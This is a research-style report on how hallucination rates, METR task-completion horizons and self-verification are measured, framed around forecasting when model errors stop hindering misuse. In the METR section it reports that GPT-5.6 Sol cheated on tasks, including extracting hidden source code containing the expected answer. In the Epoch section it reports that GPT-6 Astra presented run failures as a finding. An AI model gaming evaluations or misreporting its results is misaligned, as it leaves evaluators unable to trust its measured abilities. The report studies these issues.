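Anthropic's models moved the other way over the summer, attempting more questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had the highest accuracy so far. Its shares of right and wrong answers were each about two points higher than Fable 5's, so its net score stayed the same. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5's accuracy at 61% and its net score at 37, so it answered 24% of questions incorrectly.

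The share of questions a model gets wrong also has to be read alongside the share it gets right. In 2025 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was wrong on 22% of questions, the same share as Fable 5 a year later. But Haiku was right on 16% and Fable 5 on 65%. When Haiku gave a definite answer, it was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, while Fable 5's definite answers were right about three times in four.

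In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower than before, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Because scores moved in different directions, subtracting a constant won't convert one version's scores into the other's, and a trend line from GPT-5's 39% on the old version to any score on the new one is meaningless.

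The leading models' results on version 1.1 differed widely as of November 2026. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and wrong on 22%, a conditional rate of about 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a conditional rate of only 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it was right on at most about 48% of questions. If it was right on 48%, it was wrong on about 2% and left half without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a conditional rate of 11%, which means it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%.

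### Why the figures move when the models don't

The conditional rate of a single model can change between tests. In June, arrowtsx.dev quoted Artificial Analysis' figure for Fable 5 as 48%, and in September Artificial Analysis reported 63.6%. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, partly to make the grading more robust. It is unclear whether this accounts for the whole difference.

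Safeguards also affect the scores. When a safety filter flagged a question to Fable 5, Anthropic's service could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In June this happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, mostly with scientific questions. Fable 5's score on some of the questions closest to misuse therefore reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Public rankings rarely include a version without such safeguards.

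Developers' internal tests are even harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% that afternoon, then changed them back. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor by the original figures and about a fifth as often by the changed ones. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions.

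Astra's 4.2% on this test is consistent with its 19% wrong-answer share on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues picked questions that frontier models find hard, and OpenAI chose PersonQA and SimpleQA because they tend to elicit hallucinations. Neither percentage measures how likely an error is to spoil the next step of someone's project, because that depends on what the person asks.

### Invented software packages

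One test closer to ordinary use measures how often models asked to write programs name packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries. In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected almost 200,000 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

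The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November he checked every name against the live registries, twice and by two methods, and the rates fell by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0%. The largest correction was for correct lines of code that refer to a real package by a slightly different name. The new figures replace the earlier ones.

The lowest rate in 2026 was 3.63%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, almost the same as the lowest in 2024, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the best models had not improved in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the retest, had a rate of 4.8%, which suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed frontier models had nearly closed. This second result is more important for forecasting misuse of open-weight models.

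Churilov did not test the strongest models of 2026. He ran the two Claude models without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini with the least reasoning its settings allow. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. As with PersonQA, the choice of unit changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named and the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

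An invented package offers little protection against misuse. The user normally finds out within seconds, when the installation fails, and can ask for an alternative. (The exception is a name that somebody else has since registered, which happened to about 1% of the invented names within six months.)

The retest suggests that checking one model against another could miss some errors. All five models invented the same 104 names at some point, and these names account for 42% of all the inventions Churilov counted. He suggests that tutorials and forum posts refer to packages by informal names, which every developer's model then learns, and that models extend one registry's naming habits to cases where they don't apply. Either way, the model has learned something false from its training text. Rewarding it for abstaining when its confidence is low may not help, because its confidence in the false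 name may be high. Unlike Kalai's birthday, which the chatbot gave differently each time, an error learned from common sources can recur in the same form, even in a competitor's model.

If developers train models to stop guessing, the second kind of error will probably make up a growing share of what remains. Errors would then be rarer but harder to notice, so the detection rate *d* may not rise as hallucinations fall.

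### Which series can be extrapolated

The conditional rate is the worst candidate. It ranged from 28% to 94% among open-weight models alone in June 2026, it rises when a model fills the gaps in its knowledge, and a developer can halve it in one release. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that hardly ever gave a definite answer, had the lowest rate, 1%, for part of 2026.

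The share of wrong answers has fallen at all three leading American developers since late 2025, but in uneven steps. Each step reflects both the model's growing knowledge and the developer's decision about how often it should guess. Only the growth in knowledge is a trend. Two developers cut guessing sharply in 2026, the third allowed more, and any of them could change course next year.

Accuracy on version 1 of AA-Omniscience is the most promising series. Artificial Analysis used the same questions and basic rules throughout, and the highest score never fell, rising from 39% in November 2025 to 56% early in 2026, 57% in the spring and 67% in September. But the series is short and its gains were uneven, with 17 of the 28 points coming in the first few months. Projecting that early pace would put the leading model near 100% by the end of 2026, while projecting the slower pace since then would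 not put it there until well into 2028. Straight-line projections are also wrong near the top of a scale, where the remaining questions are the hardest. OpenAI expects accuracy never to reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could determine. The series has also ended, and its replacement began only in October.

Such an extrapolation shows how fast models acquire specialised knowledge, but it doesn't give *p*, because most steps in a real project are easier than these questions and the user can often look things up. For easy steps, *p* is much higher but still below 1. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right four times in a row, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question,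 the average was 86%. Four independent answers at 97% would all be right 89% of the time, so the simple formula for long plans only slightly overestimates success here. Most of the mistakes involved pictures, however, so they would affect a text-only plan less.

A test that scores whole pieces of work would be more useful for forecasting than one that scores single facts. Artificial Analysis now grades a set of legal tasks this way, giving no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. Two or three years of results on a fixed set of such tasks would help a forecaster more than any hallucination rate published so far.

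Until then, forecasters can reasonably extrapolate accuracy and treat a model's readiness to guess as a choice developers make. They can then work out two cases for the same year and level of knowledge, one where the model guesses and one where it abstains.

### How abstaining and misleading hinder a user

The two cases can differ enormously. Suppose a project depends on ten facts as hard as the questions in AA-Omniscience, and one wrong fact ruins it. One user has a model like Fable 5.1, right on 68% of questions, wrong on 22% and without a full answer on 10%. Another has a model like Gemini 4 Argon, right on 48%, wrong on 2% and without a full answer on 50%. The chance of ending up with all ten facts depends on how many of the missing answers each user can find elsewhere:

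| Missing answers found elsewhere | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Half | 4% | 4% |
| All | 8% | 82% |

A user with nowhere else to look does better with the guessing model, because its guesses are sometimes right. The abstaining model is far better for a user with a library, a search engine and some training. Its five answers are almost all correct, and its blanks show him which five facts to look up. The guessing model leaves him with, on average, two wrong facts that look just like the right ones.

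The table leaves out the cost of acting on a wrong answer, such as the burned-out control board. A misleading answer can therefore do more to stop a misuser whose physical project has a small budget than the table indicates.

On dangerous subjects, abstention probably hinders an attacker more than it would hinder someone repairing an appliance, because he can't ask openly and some of the missing facts may be hard to find anywhere. But he can take the unanswered questions to a second model. If Fable 5.1 can correctly answer every question that Argon can, it would give about one right answer for every wrong one on the questions Argon left open. That is no better than using Fable 5.1 alone, except that he would know which answers to distrust and could spend his time and money checking those.

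Web search widens the gap between the two kinds of model. Jackson and colleagues observe that models with poor judgement of their own knowledge use tools when they don't need them and ignore them when they do. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer itself before it replies, but nothing prompts a confidently wrong model to search. When the information is public, search therefore tends to fill in answers the model would have left blank, while confident errors tend to remain unless the model catches them in its own checks.

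This affects how to score a forecast such as the earlier sample, which allows wrong advice to account for no more than one failure in ten. A model that abstained on every difficult question would meet that condition but help hardly anyone, so it would fail the forecast's other requirement, that 30 in 100 novices succeed. Reviewers of failed attempts should still record missing advice separately from wrong advice, because a single update that adds web search could supply much of the missing advice without correcting the wrong advice.

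## Long tasks: measuring and extrapolating how much work models finish without failing

A malicious project usually takes hours or weeks of connected work, and a model can answer single factual questions well without being able to finish such a project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on whole tasks and reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

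The headline horizon is measured at 50% success, mostly on software tasks. It has grown exponentially for years, which makes it the most tempting series to extrapolate, but a forecast of when errors will stop hindering misuse may need a horizon measured at a higher success rate and on other kinds of work.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They earn extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no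 successful times, a researcher usually estimates the length.

The model then attempts each task about six times, with tools and a generous computing budget. A program marks each attempt as pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating, which normally counts as failure.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as:

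chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and β for each model so that the curve matches its results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the expression in the first brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

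A model with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have shown mixed results after six attempts. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the model can do. A malicious user may already have a reliable assistant for some tasks of this length, while trying again would not help with the tasks the model always fails.

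### The trend since 2019

METR's first paper, published in March 2025, covered twelve models released from 2019 onwards and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes. Early in 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of the estimates on the new tasks:

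| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the fix cut some of them by 20%. Only the Opus 4.6 figure dates from after the fix. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives corrected figures of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2.

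The doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, but it is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper even though the models didn't change.

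*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post and discussion, estimated that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. As of November 2026, results on METR's tasks showed no sign of a slowdown.

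METR had trouble measuring the strongest models for much of 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best models could not do. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In mid-2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity and to its policy of publishing only estimates it has confidence in.

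In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and endorsed none of them. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts involving cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

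METR resumed its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September would take 1.7 doublings, or one about every four months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but they fit the earlier trend.

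### From 50% to 99%

A user with one expensive attempt would want better odds than 50%. The simplest way to estimate a horizon at higher reliability is to assume that the model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* of work, as in the formula for long plans, with minutes in place of steps:

chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

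If a model's 50% horizon is *h*, its horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(1/2). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a sixty-ninth. A model with a 50% horizon of 17 hours, just above the point where METR's older tasks stop giving reliable measurements, would complete tasks 99% of the time only if they took a person 15 minutes or less.

The 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach 17 hours. That would take 39 months at 196 days per doubling, 26 months at 131 days, and 18 months at the pace since 2024. These estimates assume that the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at high reliability because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, but it has not measured that trend.

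Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons, both of which METR measures, tests the assumption of a constant failure rate. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5, and for o3 as 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about ten. In all three cases, the 80% horizon was shorter relative to the 50% horizon than a constant rate predicts.

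The table shows how much this matters for a model with a 17-hour horizon. The second row uses METR's curve with the slope implied by GPT-5's two figures, and the third uses the curve Ord favours, in which an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings needed for 17 hours at 99% | Time at 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.5 hours | 15 minutes | 6.1 | 26 months |
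| METR's curve, GPT-5's slope | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 8.1 | 35 months |
| Ord's falling failure rate | 2.6 hours | 53 seconds | 10.2 | 44 months |

So 26 months is probably too short if the measured ratios are right, but there are good reasons to think they are too large. METR's curve can hardly accommodate a strong model failing a very easy task, so when Opus 4.6 fails one, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the record was now better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio between them fell from about ten to about four and a half.

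METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, and both changes narrow the gap between the two. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting gave every model the same slope. If that version is right, the ratio between the horizons is the same for all models, and its apparent growth from o3 to Opus 4.6 is noise. This supports using a single doubling time for both horizons, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is closer to three or five.

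None of these curves is trustworthy at the 99% success level. In METR's experiment, the edited record contained no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, yet the 99% horizon on the fitted curve is about four minutes. On the unedited record, the horizon is less than half a minute, so a few results on trivial tasks can change the estimate about tenfold.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that becomes reliable on three-minute tasks should soon be reliable on half-hour ones too, so the difference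 between the table's first two rows, 15 minutes and four minutes, may reflect very little difference in ability.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a hundred attempts, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, as GPT-5's results show, and METR's whole set had only 228 tasks.

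On some kinds of work, there may be no task short enough for 99% success. A person needs only moments for each question in Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*, yet even the best models scored below 99% on a single try, so they had no 99% horizon on such questions at all. (Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes failures more common than on ordinary easy questions.)

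METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, so 99% is a very strict standard for a task of several hours. Many malicious users would also accept worse odds. At a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 17 hours would finish a 30-hour plan about 29% of the time, nearly the 30 successes in 100 used in the earlier sample forecast. The date when the 99% horizon reaches the length of a plan is therefore a late estimate of when errors stop hindering misuse. By then, errors would hardly hinder anyone whose project resembled the test tasks, but some users would have been succeeding for years.

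How many long tasks a user can complete with a model depends on whether they can retry. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports that of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. A user who could recognise a failure and start again might eventually complete 14, while one who had to succeed on the first try could rely on the model for only four.

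### How far the estimates can be wrong

Because the horizon grows exponentially, even a large error in its present value changes a forecast less than one might expect. If a model's true horizon is half the published figure, the forecast date moves by one doubling, or about four months. The main doubts about METR's figures can be converted into months in the same way, at 131 days per doubling:

| Source of doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
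|---|---|---|
| Leaving out publicly available tasks (Opus 4.6) | from 12 hours to 7.2 | 3 months |
| A systematic error in the human times | a factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Confidence interval (Opus 4.6) | anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours | 16 months from end to end |
| Counting cheating as success (GPT-5.6 Sol) | from 11.3 hours to over 270 | 20 months or more |

The public tasks changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 so much because it did extremely well on a handful of them, mostly optimisation problems, which it is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate. A few tasks can change the estimate this much because there are so few long ones.

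The human times for those long tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, so the best models' horizons are probably too high. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

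*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human times, which makes tasks that many people failed look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because an error that affects all models alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

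Cheating has the largest effect, and how to treat it depends on the misuse. For physical projects, METR is right to count cheating as failure, because there is no hidden answer key for the model to find. Hacking, however, consists of finding and exploiting bugs, so a forecast about it should probably treat some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as evidence of skill.

The months in the table depend on the trend continuing. A wrong doubling time shifts the forecast more than any of these errors except the last. Six doublings take 18 months at the pace since 2024 and 39 months at the pace since 2019, a difference of 21 months.

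### Work that is harder to check

METR's older tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. A model can usually run its code, see it fail and try something else, so the time horizon already reflects errors that the model noticed and fixed. In a physical project with slower feedback, an equally knowledgeable model would finish less.

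METR warns against applying the horizon to other work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 131 days, each factor of ten shifts a forecast by about 14 months. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

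One likely reason is training. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and work in mathematics and code can be scored automatically, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment, as choosing a sound plan does, and models did poorly on them. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

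OpenAI published figures from its own research work the same week, in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours at most on those research tasks, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about a working week.

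In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam (2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success and calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would put OpenAI's internal horizon about 22 months behind the extrapolation. Naam also found that this internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, which would make the lag longer than 22 months. But four months is a short period, and staff who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate while the agents improved.

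The Remote Labor Index offers a longer record of messy work. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index began in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). After six months the best score was still below 5% (HCAMag, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

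A forecaster who extended the first six months in a straight line would have expected less than 8% by then. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% was steeper partly because a long project succeeds only if every step does, so fewer failures per step can greatly raise the completion rate. If every project were a chain of equally risky steps, the failure rate per step would have had to fall to about a quarter of its starting value, halving twice in just over a year. The length of task that models could finish at a fixed success rate would then have doubled about every six months, more slowly than METR's horizon but in the same range.

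However, arithmetic explains only part of it. Two evenly spaced halvings would have put the score at about 16% after six months, but the actual score was less than a third of that. Progress on these projects seems to have sped up in the second half of the year, unless the earlier testing missed some of the best agents.

In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 of its staff's own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports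 that Epoch repeated the test in November 2026 with six models, including those two, and that again none met the employee standard.

Some mistakes were easier to notice than others. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so cluttered that anyone could see the problem. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that was much harder to spot. It gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would question that result, but a novice would probably believe it and plan the next experiment around it, so errors like this still hinder misuse.

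Epoch's average also excludes a basic chart-making task. The researchers removed it because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Errors therefore no longer matter for some tasks, but they still spoil others done by the same model.

METR's chart is more useful to a forecaster for its slope than for its level. The starting level should come from a test that resembles the project being forecast, and the forecaster should try doubling times of both four and six months. Attacking computer systems is close to METR's tasks, so METR's published horizons may need little adjustment there. A project that depends on judgment and gets feedback late may start five doublings lower, which means a delay of 22 months at METR's pace or 30 months with a six-month doubling time.

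Forecasts about open-weight models need to allow for a further delay. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. At 131 days per doubling, that lag corresponds to a horizon about a third as long as that of the best closed models.

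## Whether models catch their own mistakes

METR's time horizons already include the benefit of errors that a model notices and fixes while it works, but they don't show how many it notices. A forecaster needs that number to estimate the detection rate, *d*. *Self-verification* means that a model checks its own work and corrects errors before handing it over. There are several ways to do it:

- The model rereads its answer and revises it, either because the user asks or, in reasoning models, unprompted.
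- It answers the same question several times and compares the results or takes a vote.
- It states how confident it is, so that the user can double-check the doubtful answers.
- It runs its code to see whether it works, or passes a proof to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.
- It searches for sources and compares them with its answer.
- A second model, or a fresh copy of the same one, reviews the work.

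A model can get new evidence about its answer by running code or searching. Rereading the answer, answering again or stating its confidence uses only information the model already has, so these checks can expose a slip but rarely an error the model makes consistently. A second model helps only where it doesn't share the first model's errors.

### Rereading

Early studies found that models were poor at correcting their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) concluded that they struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, although running code, searching and using a calculator helped. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), models became less accurate when users challenged their answers. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) attributed the problem to difficulty finding mistakes, since models could correct them once told where they were. *Can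 Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) surveyed such work and noted that the corrected answers were often worse than the originals.

More recent studies find that the result depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without any feedback. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that a list of conditions holds. Such puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution by going through the list. On average, rereading removed 66% of the errors on these puzzles. The results for one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, show how much less it helped elsewhere:

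| Per 100 questions | Wrong at first | Of these, fixed | Right at first | Of these, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 24 | 18 | 76 | 0 |
| Open-ended reasoning problems | 71 | 10 | 29 | 7 |
| Expert exam questions | 89 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

On the exam, the model changed most of its few right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did better but still corrected only 16% of its wrong answers and replaced 27% of its right answers with wrong ones.

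Models also can't always fix the errors they notice. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same multiple-choice mathematics questions twice. The models revised their wrong answers three to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but their accuracy hardly changed. The people, who were not experts, improved from 83% to 88%. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the models fixed between 17% and 41% of them. Picking at random among the three remaining options would have fixed 33%. Most of these models dated from 2024, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern. The formula for long plans assumes that a second attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic when the model doesn't know the answer.

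Reasoning models recheck their work as they go, but this doesn't always help much. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in these models' reasoning with their final answer. Final accuracy depended mostly on the first answer, and the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that 22% to 35% of reasoning models' self-corrections began with a suspicion, without any visible sign of error. Ordinary models almost never did this. Many of the suspicions were false alarms, but a model has to act on suspicion to catch errors that show no visible sign.

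Detection could also improve suddenly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a signal inside models that predicts which errors they can correct, even when their behaviour does not. If developers can train models to act on that signal, models could catch more of their mistakes without knowing more.

Some evidence points the other way. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models whether their wrong solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. DeepSeek's model was the most accurate, but when asked to check its wrong solutions it corrected only 17% of them, compared with 27% and 29% for the other two. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder to correct. If so, self-correction gets harder as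 accuracy rises. But DeepSeek's model made only 30 errors, too few to test this explanation reliably. Li also didn't measure how often the models rejected correct solutions, so a high detection rate could just reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong.

### Stated confidence

A model that can't correct an error could still warn the user about it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same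 as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105).

A model's stated confidence can warn users about errors only if it varies from answer to answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 83% of them were right, so a user would not have known which ones to check.

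A model's confidence estimates can help someone choose which problems to attempt even when they are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures (10%). Still, it settled 24% of those it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 7% of the rest. Models' estimates may be more accurate once they are working on a problem. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated its confidence while writing proofs in theoretical computer science. Its stated confidence was typically within 4 to 12 percentage points of the share of proofs that a separate verifier accepted, depending on its effort setting.

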